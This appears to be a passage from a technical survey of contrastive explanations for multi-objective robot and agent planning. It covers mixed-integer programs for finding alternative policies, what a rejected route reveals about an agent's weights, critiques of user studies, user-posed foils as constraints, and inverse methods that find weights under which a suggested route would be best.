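Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $C_j$ is the cost of objective $j$ (rescaled if necessary to make the objectives comparable), and $k_j$ is its original weight. The weight $k_i'$ on the objective to be improved is much smaller than before, so the search aims to meet the limit at the least cost on the other objectives.

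With a limit of 9 minutes, routes A and B both qualify, and the search returns B because it has fewer collisions. With a limit of 6 minutes, only A qualifies.

Under the original weights, A and B both have a weighted sum of 13, so the search could return either. With the smaller weight of 0.01 per minute, the sums are 8.05 for A and 5.08 for B, so the search returns B. The weight shouldn't be zero, because then a route with 0.5 collisions that took 8.5 minutes would tie with B, even though B dominates it.

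With any positive weight, the result is Pareto-optimal among the policies the search considers. A policy that dominated it would also meet the limit and have a lower cost, so the search would have found that policy instead. The result does not have to be supported, so route B can appear in an explanation.

The planner repeats the search for each objective and finds at most one alternative for each. Route C already has the fewest collisions, so the only alternative in this example is a quicker route.

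### The mixed-integer program

Four routes are easy to check by hand, but a building with 30 junctions and three actions at each has $3^{30}$ deterministic policies, about 200 trillion. Sukkerd and colleagues search them with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are linear and some of the variables must be whole numbers.

Its main variables are the occupation measures $x_{sa}$, which *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2014) defines as the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Khan and colleagues' explanations used the same kind of frequency for a policy that was already known, whereas here the frequencies are the unknowns and the policy is derived from them. These variables make every expected total a sum. For example, the expected number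 of collisions is the expected number of times the robot makes each move, multiplied by the expected collisions per move and added up over all moves.

The program minimises the modified cost:

$$\min_{x,\Delta} \; \sum_{s}\sum_{a} x_{sa}\, C^{(i)}(s,a)$$

The first group of constraints makes sure that the numbers describe a possible journey. Let $out(s) = \sum_a x_{sa}$ be the expected number of times the robot acts in state $s$, and let $in(s) = \sum_{s',a} x_{s'a}\,T(s',a,s)$ be the expected number of times it arrives there. If $G$ is the set of goal states, then

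$$
\begin{aligned}
in(s) &= out(s) \quad \text{for every state except the start and the goals}\\
in(s_0) + 1 &= out(s_0)\\
\sum_{g \in G} in(g) &= 1 \quad \text{and every } x_{sa} \geq 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The robot leaves each ordinary state as many times as it enters it. It leaves the start state one more time than it enters it, and it reaches a goal exactly once.

The second group forces the policy to be deterministic. Each pair of a state and an action gets a binary variable $\Delta_{sa}$, which is 1 if the policy may take that action there and 0 if not:

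$$\sum_a \Delta_{sa} \leq 1, \qquad \frac{x_{sa}}{X} \leq \Delta_{sa}, \qquad \Delta_{sa} \in \{0,1\}$$

$X$ is a constant at least as large as any possible $x_{sa}$. When $\Delta_{sa}$ is 0, the second inequality forces $x_{sa}$ to be 0 as well. Since at most one $\Delta_{sa}$ in each state can be 1, the robot has only one action there. The last constraint is the limit on the objective to be improved:

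$$\sum_s\sum_a x_{sa}\, QA_i(s,a) \leq \theta_i$$

After solving the program, the planner constructs the policy by choosing, in each state, the action whose $x_{sa}$ is above zero. For robots that work indefinitely, such as patrol robots, a similar program with a second set of variables minimises the average cost per step.

The delivery example shows what the binary variables are for. Treat the choice of route as a single action, so that the four occupation measures sum to 1. With a limit of 9 minutes, the last constraint is

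$$5x_A + 8x_B + 10x_C + 11x_D \leq 9$$

Without the binary variables, the best solution is $x_A = 0.2$ and $x_C = 0.8$. The robot would take A on one trip in five and C on the others, averaging 9 minutes and 0.24 collisions. These averages are a better trade-off than B, but the robot has only one parcel to deliver. Sukkerd and colleagues exclude randomised policies for this reason, and because deterministic ones are simpler to describe.

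Mixtures like this are normal when a search must meet limits. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove that under mild conditions a problem with $J$ limits has an optimal solution that mixes no more than $J+1$ deterministic policies. A problem with one limit therefore needs at most two, here A and C. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that, for a class of MDPs that eventually stop, a mixture of finitely many deterministic policies can match the value vector of any policy. The recipient therefore loses little if randomised policies are left out, because the values of those policies are only averages of the values of deterministic ones.

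The binary variables make the program harder to solve. A linear program can be solved in polynomial time, but a mixed-integer program can take exponential time in the worst case. Sukkerd and colleagues adapted their program from *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2005), which used mixed-integer programming to find optimal deterministic policies where previous methods could find only randomised ones. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) has since presented an algorithm that efficiently finds near-optimal deterministic policies for a broad class of constraints. This algorithm could help in large buildings, but a near-optimal alternative might be slightly dominated by another policy, and the explanation would then overstate what the robot has to give up.

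### How much better the alternative should be

The simplest choice is to set $\theta_i$ just below what the chosen policy achieves, so that the search finds the next possible improvement. In a real building, this might be a route that is three seconds quicker and otherwise almost the same, so the recipient would learn very little from the comparison. A stricter limit gives a clearer contrast, but there may be no policy that meets it. In the example, a limit below 5 minutes would rule out every route.

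Sukkerd and colleagues therefore also describe a soft limit, which the alternative may exceed at a price. They add a variable $v_i$ for the size of the excess and a penalty $\phi_i(v_i)$ to the cost:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{x,\Delta,v} \; &\sum_s\sum_a x_{sa}\, C^{(i)}(s,a) + \phi_i(v_i)\\
\text{such that} \; &\sum_s\sum_a x_{sa}\, QA_i(s,a) \leq D_i\\
&\sum_s\sum_a x_{sa}\, QA_i(s,a) - v_i \leq \theta_i, \qquad v_i \geq 0
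\end{aligned}
$$

$D_i$ is the chosen policy's value on objective $i$, so the alternative can't be worse than the chosen policy on the objective it is meant to improve. The other constraints stay the same.

The shape of the penalty affects which alternatives can appear. Suppose routes A, B and C exceed a soft limit of 6 minutes by 0, 2 and 4 minutes, and have collision costs of 8, 5 and 1 (the small weight on time makes no difference here). If each excess minute adds $p$, the totals are $8$, $5 + 2p$ and $1 + 4p$. C is lowest when $p$ is below 1.75 and A is lowest when it is above, so B is never chosen. Linear penalties therefore have the same weakness as linear weights. If the penalty is instead $p$ times the square of the excess, the totals are $8$, $5 + 4p$ and $1 + 16p$, and B is lowest when $p$ is between 1/3 and 3/4. Sukkerd and colleagues allow quadratic penalties like this, which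 a mixed-integer linear program can approximate with a series of straight lines.

The calculation also shows that the search can return route C itself if the penalty is too light, because the constraint with $D_i$ allows an alternative equal to the chosen policy. If a program then reported that no quicker route exists, the report would be false. Requiring a small minimum improvement would prevent this error.

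Sukkerd and colleagues consider the choice of $\theta_i$ and $\phi_i$ beyond the scope of their paper and suggest that a user's question could supply the limit. But the choice determines what the user can learn about the robot's weights.

### What a rejected alternative reveals about the weights

If a planner chooses policy $\pi$ over $\pi'$ because its weighted total is lower, then

$$\sum_j k_j \left(J_j^{\pi'} - J_j^{\pi}\right) \geq 0$$

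If time and collisions are the only objectives and the agent rejects a quicker route, $k$ is at least the number of minutes that route would save divided by the number of collisions it would add.

| Time limit | Alternative | Time saved | Extra collisions | What the rejection implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 but under 10 minutes | B | 2 minutes | 0.4 | $k$ is above 5 |
| At least 5 but under 8 minutes | A | 5 minutes | 0.7 | $k$ is above 7.14 |
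| Under 5 minutes | None | – | – | Nothing |

The recipient whose own $k$ is 6 would be best off with A. If the limit is 9 minutes, the robot tells her that it rejected B. She agrees, and may conclude that the robot shares her priorities. With a limit of 6 minutes, she would see A and object. Here the smallest improvement produces a fully correct explanation that leaves her satisfied with a route worse for her than A.

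B is uninformative because it is unsupported. Any $k$ for which C beats A also makes C beat B, so the rejection of B adds no information beyond the rejection of A. With two objectives, the nearest supported policy on each side determines the whole range of weights for which the chosen policy is best. An explanation meant to reveal the weights would naturally show those policies. But B is the right route for the person who must have her parcel within nine minutes, and an explanation that showed only supported policies would never mention it.

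The rejection of A also gives no upper bound on $k$. C has the fewest collisions of any route, so the robot had no safer route to reject, and the recipient can't tell whether $k$ is 8 or 800. The difference doesn't affect this delivery, but it might matter on another floor, where avoiding a slight chance of a bump could mean a half-hour detour.

With more objectives, a reader can infer less from each rejected alternative about how much any one objective matters. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) gives the example of a robot that chooses a five-minute, somewhat intrusive route with 0.2 expected collisions. It rejects a route that is a minute shorter but very intrusive, with 0.4 expected collisions. This implies that the robot gives less weight to saving a minute than to avoiding the extra collisions and intrusion together. The extra collisions alone might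 have been enough for it to reject the shorter route, or it might give them little weight and have rejected the route mostly to protect privacy. Juozapaitis and colleagues' minimal explanations would settle this, because they compare the weighted sizes of the reasons.

With three or more objectives, a more serious problem is that the robot's own weights help to choose the alternative. In the delivery example, privacy could be a third objective, with each entry into a private area counted as 5 minutes. Routes A and C enter none, while a new route E takes 5 minutes, has 0.1 collisions and enters two private areas. When the planner looks for a quicker route, it compares A and E on everything except time. A's collisions count as 8 minutes, while E's collisions and intrusions count as 11, so it presents A. C is already as good as any route on collisions and privacy, so A is the only alternative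 in the explanation.

A recipient might agree that a collision is worth ten minutes but not mind the robot passing through offices. By her weights, the totals are 6 for E, 11 for C and 13 for A, where lower is better. The explanation shows her A, and she rightly prefers C. It leaves out E because of the agent's weight on passing through offices, so she never sees the one alternative that could have revealed that she disagrees with that weight.

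An explanation can also give people the weights, or enough information to work them out. Sukkerd and colleagues' explanations can include how much each objective contributes to the total cost, so a recipient who learns that 0.1 collisions contribute 1 can work out that $k$ is 10. But weights can be hard to interpret when the planner has rescaled the objectives. In an example from *A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning* (Nilsson, 2023), the planner divides each cost by the lowest cost that any path achieves. The lowest collision cost is 1 and the shortest travel time is 3.414, so even with equal weights, a unit of collision cost counts more than three times as much as a unit of time. Describing an alternative policy in minutes and collisions avoids this difficulty, though it gives only a bound.

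### The experiment in detail

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people from the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They excluded seven who failed comprehension checks. Of the 99 who remained, 49 saw only the robot's route and its expected values, and 50 also saw one to three alternatives with the template text.

Each participant received one of 16 cost profiles, which gave a price in dollars for each unit of each objective, such as $1 for every second of travel time. The participant then judged three routes, one on each of three maps. The maps had the same corridors but had obstacles and private areas in different places. There were 48 different questions, and participants gave 297 answers in total. For each route, participants worked out the total cost under their profile, with a calculator if they wanted one. They then decided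 whether it was the best route available and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. They could not see the weights the robot had used, which differed from those in their profile for half of the questions.

The 3.8-fold effect of the alternatives was on the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Sukkerd and colleagues describe it as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not probabilities. Their fitted model has an intercept of 0.75, to which it adds 1.34 for participants who saw alternatives and −1.01 for questions where the weights differed. If the sum is $z$, the probability of a correct answer is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. For an average participant and an average question, this gives:

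| | Robot's weights matched the participant's | Robot's weights differed |
|---|---|---|
| Without alternatives | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| With alternatives | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The probability of being correct thus rose by a factor of about 1.3 when the weights matched and 1.7 when they differed. (It could not have risen by a factor of 3.8 from either starting point, since the result would be above 1.)

The table also shows that, without alternatives, people accepted about 68% of the routes that were best for them and 56% of those that were not. They could barely tell the two apart, and they leaned towards agreeing with the robot. Garlan makes the same observation about the raw answers and calls it potential overtrust. People did much better with alternatives, accepting 89% of the right routes, though they still accepted 25% of the wrong ones.

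Confidence rose by 0.42 points on the scale from 0 to 4 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.74). Sukkerd and colleagues also combined confidence and correctness into a score from −4 to +4, which counts confidence as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. The alternatives raised this score by 1.72 (1.03 to 2.42). For people who judged a mismatched route without alternatives, the model predicts a score of about −0.24, which means slightly more total confidence in wrong answers than in right ones.

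### Understanding the robot or finding a better route

Sukkerd and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the explanations helped people understand the robot's reasoning. They argue that people can correctly judge whether a route is the best available only if they understand how the planner traded off the objectives, so success at the task can serve as a proxy for understanding.

However, the design doesn't support this inference, because only one group saw any alternatives. Suppose a participant has the robot's route C, the alternative A and a profile in which a collision is worth six minutes. She calculates that C scores 10.6 and A scores 9.8, where lower is better, and correctly answers that C is not the best. She can do this by applying the same arithmetic to both routes, without reading why the robot rejected A or knowing that the robot has weights.

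People who weren't shown alternatives had a much harder task, because they had to find a better route on the map themselves and estimate its time, collisions and intrusiveness. When Nilsson asked people to work out the best path through a small map by hand, one said, "It is far too complex to consider all possible routes." The planner had done this work for the group that saw alternatives. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the search finds useful alternatives, but it doesn't test whether the template text adds anything.

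A third group that saw the same alternatives and their values, but no text about the robot's decision, would have separated the two. Alternatively, asking participants to predict the robot's route on a new map, or to estimate how many minutes it would give up to avoid a collision, would have tested their understanding directly. Someone who had only compared totals would do badly on such questions.

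A driving study by Omeiza and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the contrast because it compared contrastive explanations with ordinary "why" explanations. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper on agents that reason from beliefs, desires and intentions, reports that the contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding, but did make them significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. So a contrast can help with a practical judgement without improving understanding, which fits the more modest interpretation of the robot experiment.

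Sukkerd and colleagues' second argument for their task withstands the objection. Robots will inevitably have the wrong weights sometimes, because people's preferences change and methods for learning them are imperfect. People therefore need to notice when a robot's choice doesn't suit them. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether they understand the planner or have simply seen a route they like better. The recipient who wants her parcel sooner would probably be satisfied with seeing a faster route.

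The assigned profiles may have understated the benefit of seeing alternatives, because in ordinary life alternatives could also help people work out their own $k$. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) draws on a long tradition in decision analysis which holds that people comparing specific options reveal trade-offs they leave out when they state their preferences in general terms. Participants who already had a price for everything could not benefit in this way. On the other hand, they could calculate exactly which route was cheapest, whereas someone with only a vague preference might be swayed by whichever alternative the planner showed.

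### Later work

No replication of the experiment appears to have been published by October 2026. Nilsson reused the project's maps in a tool that lets people change the weights and see how the route changes, with a short text contrasting the paths. Seven people tried it while thinking aloud and generally found it helpful, but he had no comparison group. *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, by Wohlrab, Cámara, Garlan and colleagues, looks at patterns across many policies rather than single alternatives.

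The closest study to a second controlled test is *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024). In it, 128 people reviewed a planner's schedules for household appliances and a battery, which were designed to keep electricity costs down. One group saw only the recommended schedule, while the other could also request alternatives and compare them with it. The second group was more satisfied, rated the schedule as more helpful and tended to report better understanding. The study has the same weakness as the robot experiment, since only one group could see alternatives. Its evidence on understanding is also weaker, because participants rated their own understanding, whereas Sukkerd and colleagues had answers they could mark as right or wrong.

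Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, applied the idea to ships. Their planner avoids collisions by scoring a fixed set of manoeuvres, each a constant change of speed and course. Each score is the sum of seven costs, including the risk of collision, breaches of the rules for preventing collisions at sea, and deviation from the planned course. The program compares the chosen manoeuvre with the ship's original route and with one other manoeuvre, which has the lowest total cost among those with a certain characteristic, such as a turn to port or a lower speed.

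This takes much less computation than solving a mixed-integer program, because the planner has already scored every candidate. It also produces alternatives that an officer would recognise, since navigators talk about turning to port rather than reducing one term of a cost function by a given amount. But the alternative may be dominated. If the best available turn to port is worse than the chosen manoeuvre in every respect, there is no trade-off to explain, though an officer who had expected a turn to port would still want to know that it was worse.

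The explanation is more one-sided than the robot's because it mentions only the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre has the largest advantage. For the delivery robot, a similar explanation would state that C has 0.7 fewer collisions than A but omit the five extra minutes. Jose and colleagues limited the explanation in this way to avoid overloading the officer, and a table beside it lists the speed and course of each option. But to judge whether the advantage outweighs the disadvantages, the officer has to work out the disadvantages from that table.

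Four experienced officers tried the system in simulated encounters with one or two other vessels. Their responses suggest that the comparisons helped them understand the planner's objectives and were most useful when several vessels were involved. But the comparisons could add to their workload, and an officer who has to approve a manoeuvre before another ship gets too close has little time to read. Jose and colleagues conclude that future systems may do better to provide such explanations on demand or only in certain situations. They picked the characteristic for each encounter by hand, guessing what a seafarer would probably ask about.

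## Answering "why not the option I expected?"

Jose and colleagues had to guess which manoeuvre an officer would ask about. A program doesn't have to guess if the person names the foil, as the recipient does when she asks "Why not route A?" It can then answer by turning her suggestion into something it can evaluate, computing what would happen if the robot followed it, and comparing the result with the robot's choice.

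Letting recipients name the foil can also reveal disagreements that an automatic search misses. In the earlier example with privacy as a third objective, the planner never showed route E, which passes through private offices, because it gave a high weight to privacy. A recipient who doesn't mind the offices could ask about E. But people rarely describe a whole route. They ask why the robot turned right or used the lift, without specifying the rest of the alternative.

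### Turning a question into a constraint

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. People most often asked why the plan included a particular action (75 questions). They also asked why it used one action rather than another at a certain point (35) and why it left an action out (17).

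Their method treats the foil as a constraint $\phi$ and adds it to the planner's model of the problem, $\Pi$. The restricted model, $\Pi \times \phi$, allows only those plans for $\Pi$ that also satisfy $\phi$. The planner solves the restricted model, and the person compares the new plan with the original. The program writes the constraint into the problem description in PDDL2.1, a standard planning language, so any planner that reads PDDL2.1 can find the alternative without modification. Actions in these models have deterministic outcomes, so each plan is a fixed sequence of timed actions.

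In their running example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, must move pallet 1 from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot has to set up a shelf before anyone can unload there, and it can't do this while holding a pallet. Only one robot fits at a shelf. In the original plan, which takes about 20 minutes, Tom sets up the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. But Tom passes shelf 6 early on, so a user might ask why he doesn't load pallet 2 then.

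To answer, the program adds a new kind of fact to the model, *has_done_load*, which is false at the start. It replaces the loading action with a copy that has the same conditions and effects but also makes this fact true. Finally, it extends the goal $G$:

$$G' = G \cup \{\textit{has\_done\_load}(\text{Tom}, \text{pallet 2}, \text{shelf 6})\}$$

A plan can now reach the goal only if Tom loads that pallet. The planner finds one that takes 23.5 minutes, about 3.5 minutes longer than the original plan. The program checks that this new plan is valid in the original model, then shows the two plans side by side with the differences in colour.

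The plan takes longer because Tom has to go to shelf 1 and set it up before he can bring a pallet there, which adds a trip, and because Jerry waits at shelf 5 for 11 minutes until Tom is out of the way. The user has to work this out from the timings, since the display shows only which actions changed and each plan's total duration. Duration is the only objective here, but the method would work equally well for a planner with several objectives, which could report a separate total for each.

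### Suggestions that leave too much open

The planner uses its own weights to fill in whatever the user leaves out. Suppose the recipient asks the delivery robot why it didn't turn left at the first junction, and the program adds a left turn there as a constraint. Route A satisfies the constraint at a cost of 13. But turning left, coming straight back and taking route C costs only 12, so the planner returns that plan, and the comparison is as unhelpful as the one from the values of a single action.

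This time the recipient can see the whole plan, including the pointless detour. She can add a second constraint that forbids turning back, and the planner will return route A. Krarup and colleagues designed their method for this kind of exchange, in which the user can add constraints to the original model or to any version she has already constrained. The exchange ends when she is satisfied, which may mean accepting the original plan, adopting a new one or deciding that her own was better.

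A warehouse plan can also include a suggested action without making use of it. When the question was why Tom didn't set up shelf 4, the planner produced a plan in which he set it up but no robot unloaded anything there. Krarup and colleagues then tried a stricter constraint, which requires the suggested action to contribute to a goal. In the new plan, which took 29 minutes, Tom unloaded a pallet onto shelf 4 and then picked it up again. Setting up the shelf was now technically necessary for unloading there, but the plan would still have worked if Tom had skipped the setup, unloading and reloading altogether.

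Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 benchmark problems, and the median extra planning time needed to answer them was under four seconds for every problem. The planner found no plan for 86 of the questions within its limit of three or six minutes. Those suggestions may still have been possible, so the accurate answer is "I found no plan", not "there is no plan". Some constraints led to better plans than the original because they steered the search away from unpromising options. The answer to "why not?" was then that the planner had missed the better plan. In one case, the constraint reduced the plan's duration from 256 to 171 time units.

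Krarup and colleagues also asked 20 people to question the warehouse plan until they were satisfied. Half saw the coloured differences and highlighted costs, and the other half saw the two plans side by side without them. The median rating of the explanations was 4 out of 5 with the highlighting and 3 without. Both groups could name foils and see the resulting plans, so the experiment tested the highlighting, not the benefit of asking one's own questions. The reported p-value is about 0.0000001, but the same t-value with 20 independent scores would give about 0.00003, so the test probably counted each person's several ratings as separate observations. Several participants wanted the program to explain the differences as well as mark them.

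Two later papers build on the method. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends it to hybrid domains, in which some quantities change continuously while the agent acts. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), users suggest changes to a plan and see how those changes affect its ethical assessment. The paper's user study found that ordinary and contrastive explanations both helped people understand the robot's moral reasoning, and contrastive ones were more effective only in some circumstances.

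### Choosing which steps to explain

A person can ask about a step only if she notices it, and a long route may have hundreds. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, select the steps for her and compare the robot's action at each one with the other actions available there. If $\rho(s')$ is the expected remaining distance from state $s'$, the expected result of an action is

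$$\omega(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\rho(s')$$

A state is critical if the difference between the highest and lowest $\omega$ exceeds a threshold that the user sets. In one example, a robot on a grid moves with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. At square 10, going east gives $0.9 \times 5.555 + 0.1 \times 6.666 \approx 5.67$ and going south gives about 9.67. The difference is 4, so square 10 is critical when the threshold is 0.

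The program can give two reasons for an action at a critical state. One is "responsibility", which is $\omega(s,a)$ minus the lowest $\omega$ available in that state. It is 4 for south and 0 for east, so east leads to the shorter route. The other is "constrictiveness", which depends on how many actions remain open at later critical states. Four remain after going east and two after going south, so the program describes east as leading to "the most flexible future route".

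The second reason may be true of the route without having influenced the robot's choice. In this example the reward counts only distance, so the robot would go east even if that left it with fewer options.

Chen and colleagues showed 100 people three maps, each with seven types of explanation, and asked them to rate their understanding and trust. Adding either reason to a single step increased understanding, while leaving out the non-critical steps reduced it. The researchers predicted that an explanation combining critical steps with both reasons would increase understanding, but it did not. In their summary, they still claim a gain for contrastive explanations overall. People did process the combined explanation faster than a full list of steps.

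Preferences followed a similar pattern. For a single step, 46% preferred the explanation that mentioned the shortest route, while 38% preferred a bare statement of the action. For the explanation that mentioned flexibility, the split was 48% to 32%. But when choosing between lists, 57.7% preferred the full list of steps and 26.3% the list of critical ones. The routes crossed a 10-by-10 grid, so even the full list was manageable, and people might feel differently about a route with a thousand steps. As in the course-advising study, participants rated their own understanding, so the evidence on understanding is weak.

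### A path drawn on a map

If the user draws a complete path, the planner has nothing to fill in. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) uses drawn paths to explain a robot's search for a missing person. In a POMDP, or partially observable MDP, the agent can't see the full state, so it maintains a belief $b$ that assigns a probability to each state it could be in. The robot doesn't know which square of a grid holds the person, and it receives noisy signals when it is within one square of them.

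The robot earns 500 for finding the target and 3 for visiting a square that the user has marked. Each of these is a feature, and $\phi(b,a)$ lists how likely each one is to occur at a given step. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals over the whole search:

$$\mu^{\pi}(b_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(b_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; \pi, b_0\right], \qquad V^{\pi}(b_0) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mu^{\pi}(b_0)$$

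The weights $\mathbf{w}$ are the rewards for each feature, so the value of a policy separates into how often each feature occurs and its weight. After the search, the user draws the path she had expected, and the program evaluates it as a fixed sequence of moves.

| Feature | Reward | Robot's policy | User's path | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | 500 | 0.731 | 0.296 | +217.5 |
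| Visiting the marked square | 3 | 0.036 | 0.684 | −1.9 |

The user's path is far better for the marked square, but the target is worth so much more that this hardly matters. She can see both the frequencies and the rewards, so she can dispute either.

She also has a good reason to ask, because the target in this search was at the end of her path. Her path would have earned a discounted reward of 334, while the robot earned 270. But the robot had to choose a path before it knew the target's location, so the feature expectations average over all the squares where the target could have been.

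Kraske and colleagues suggest telling the user that the robot's policy finds the target about twice as often as her path. The ratio in the table is nearer 2.5, but the table's figures are not quite probabilities, because discounting makes late finds count for less. The figures are consistent with a five-by-five grid and a discount factor of 0.95. On those assumptions, her path would cross 9 of the 25 squares and find the target 36% of the time. The robot's policy would find it at least 73% of the time, since discounting can only lower the figure, so "about twice" is a cautious estimate.

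But the comparison is unfair to her, because the robot's policy reacts to signals while her path is fixed. If she received a strong signal from the next square, she would presumably leave her path to look there, but in the program's calculation she walks past. The robot's advantage of 217.5 therefore comes from both a better search plan and the ability to change course.

Kraske and colleagues call this a substantial assumption and say that explanations should account for how observations would change the user's plan, ideally without requiring much more input from her. If the robot's policy is optimal, no reactive version of her plan could beat it under the robot's weights, so the conclusion that the robot's policy is better still holds. But the program may miscalculate the size of the sacrifice. A fairer foil would visit the marked square first and react to signals throughout, searching as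 well as possible after that first visit. She could then judge how much she would sacrifice by going to that square first. Kraske and colleagues leave the automatic wording of explanations to future work and did not test their examples on users.

### When the suggestion is impossible

In Kraske and colleagues' other example, the user draws a path to a marked square that the robot can't reach on its battery. The program cuts the path short where the robot would have to stop. Both policies then have a feature expectation of 0 for that square, so she can't tell from these values whether the robot was unable to go there or chose not to. The sample explanation mentions the battery, but that detail comes from knowledge of the problem, not from the feature expectations.

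Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, deal with this case by checking the suggestion before comparing costs. They study planners that compute a trajectory $\xi$, such as the movement of a robot's arm, with a cost $C[\xi]$. If the user's trajectory $\xi_B$ breaks a constraint, the program looks for a feasible one nearby:

$$\xi_C = \arg\min_{\xi}\; C[\xi] + \alpha \sum_t \|\xi(t) - \xi_B(t)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to all constraints}$$

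The constant $\alpha$ determines how closely the new trajectory must follow the user's. In one simulation, the robot reached for a handle and the user asked why it didn't approach from the front. The suggested movement would have made the robot bump into an object behind it. The program found a similar movement without the collision, prompted the user to confirm that this was the one they meant, and explained that the robot's original movement had a lower cost.

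Brandão and colleagues also distinguish lower cost from other reasons a planner might not follow a suggestion, such as the robot's arm being too short, furniture blocking the way, or the planner stopping too early. In another simulation, a planner missed the user's suggested route around a table when limited to 10 seconds but found one close to it when given about 30 seconds, so it would have been wrong to tell her that her route was worse.

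Twenty-nine people with experience of motion planning rated four explanations, and their median satisfaction with each was 6 out of 7. Their median rating of how well ordinary planners explain failures was 4. The difference is encouraging, but they rated ordinary planners from memory and the new explanations from prepared examples, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Several also wanted to know why the slower search took longer, for instance whether the route had a narrow passage.

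### What would have made it the best choice

The recipient can also ask what would have to be different for the robot to choose her route. In *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021) answer this for paths through a map by finding changes to the map that would make the expected path optimal. This is an inverse shortest-path problem, because it starts with the path and works back to the costs. They report that their methods were up to a thousand times faster than general search methods. In their user study, people found these explanations more satisfactory than explanations based on cost, and the explanations improved understanding more.

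There are usually many possible answers. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) notes that infinitely many cost functions may make the same path optimal. A useful explanation therefore needs a small change, ideally the smallest. Alsheeb and Brandão (2023) apply this idea to road networks, looking for the fewest changes to factors such as congestion, speed limits and one-way rules. *Why did my robot choose this path?* uses a similar method for off-road robots, with explanations that refer to slopes and obstacles.

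The same approach works for weights. Given the robot's weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a foil $\pi_f$, the program solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}' \geq 0}\; \|\mathbf{w}' - \mathbf{w}\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_j w_j'\left(J_j^{\pi_f} - J_j^{\pi}\right) \leq 0 \;\text{ for every policy } \pi$$

The method looks for the weights closest to the agent's own under which no other policy beats the foil. If the foil is route A, the weight $k$ on collisions must be at most 10 for A to match B, at most 7.14 to match C and at most 30 to match D, so all three hold only when $k$ is at most 7.14. The robot uses $k = 10$, so it can answer: "I would have taken A if one collision had counted as less than 7.14 minutes, but I count it as 10." The recipient whose own $k$ is 6 then knows how much she and the robot disagree.

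In the three-objective example, the weight on privacy must change for route E to be the best. Changing $k$ would not help E against C because the two routes have equally many collisions. E takes five minutes less than C but enters two private areas, so it becomes the best route when each entry counts as less than 2.5 minutes instead of five. The planner's own choice of alternative concealed this disagreement about privacy.

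The program finds no solution for route B because B is unsupported, so it should tell the recipient that no weights on time and collisions would make the robot choose B. If it instead compared B only with C, it might tell her that the robot would choose B with $k$ below 5. She could then persuade the building manager to set $k$ to 4, and the robot would take A.

The robot can still tell her what else would make it choose B. It would do so under a different rule, such as taking the route with the fewest collisions among those under nine minutes, or after a change in the building. At $k = 10$, B becomes the best route if its expected collisions fall from 0.5 to below 0.3, perhaps because someone clears a corridor, or if its time falls from eight minutes to below six. Each change alters only one number, so which counts as smaller depends on how the program compares minutes with collisions. It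 would be better to show her both, since she may know which is easier to arrange.

No positive weights would make the robot choose route D either, because C dominates it. But B is the right route for someone with a nine-minute deadline. If the robot told people only that no weights lead to their route, the person who asked about B might wrongly conclude that it was as bad as D.

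## Explaining which goals cannot be met together

The recipient who wants route B would get a clearer answer if she stated her wishes as limits, such as delivery within nine minutes and at most 0.5 expected collisions. B meets both limits and D meets neither, so a program that checks them can distinguish the two routes without mentioning weights. It could also report if no route met all her limits.

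In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) describe a program that takes a list of properties the user would like a plan to have and works out which of them exclude each other. If the user asks why the plan lacks one of these properties, the program shows what she would have to give up to get it.

An exclusion holds for every possible plan, whereas Krarup and colleagues' method answers the same kind of question with a single new plan, which may differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the question. In their warehouse example, a user can't tell whether Jerry has to wait 11 minutes in every plan where Tom loads pallet 2, or only in the one the planner found.

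### Conflicts among goals

Suppose a truck has three packages to deliver and 13 units of fuel, which is enough to deliver any two of them but not all three. The three deliveries then form a minimal unsolvable subset. A set of goals $G$ is a minimal unsolvable subset if no plan achieves all of $G$, but every smaller set $G' \subsetneq G$ has a plan that achieves all of it.

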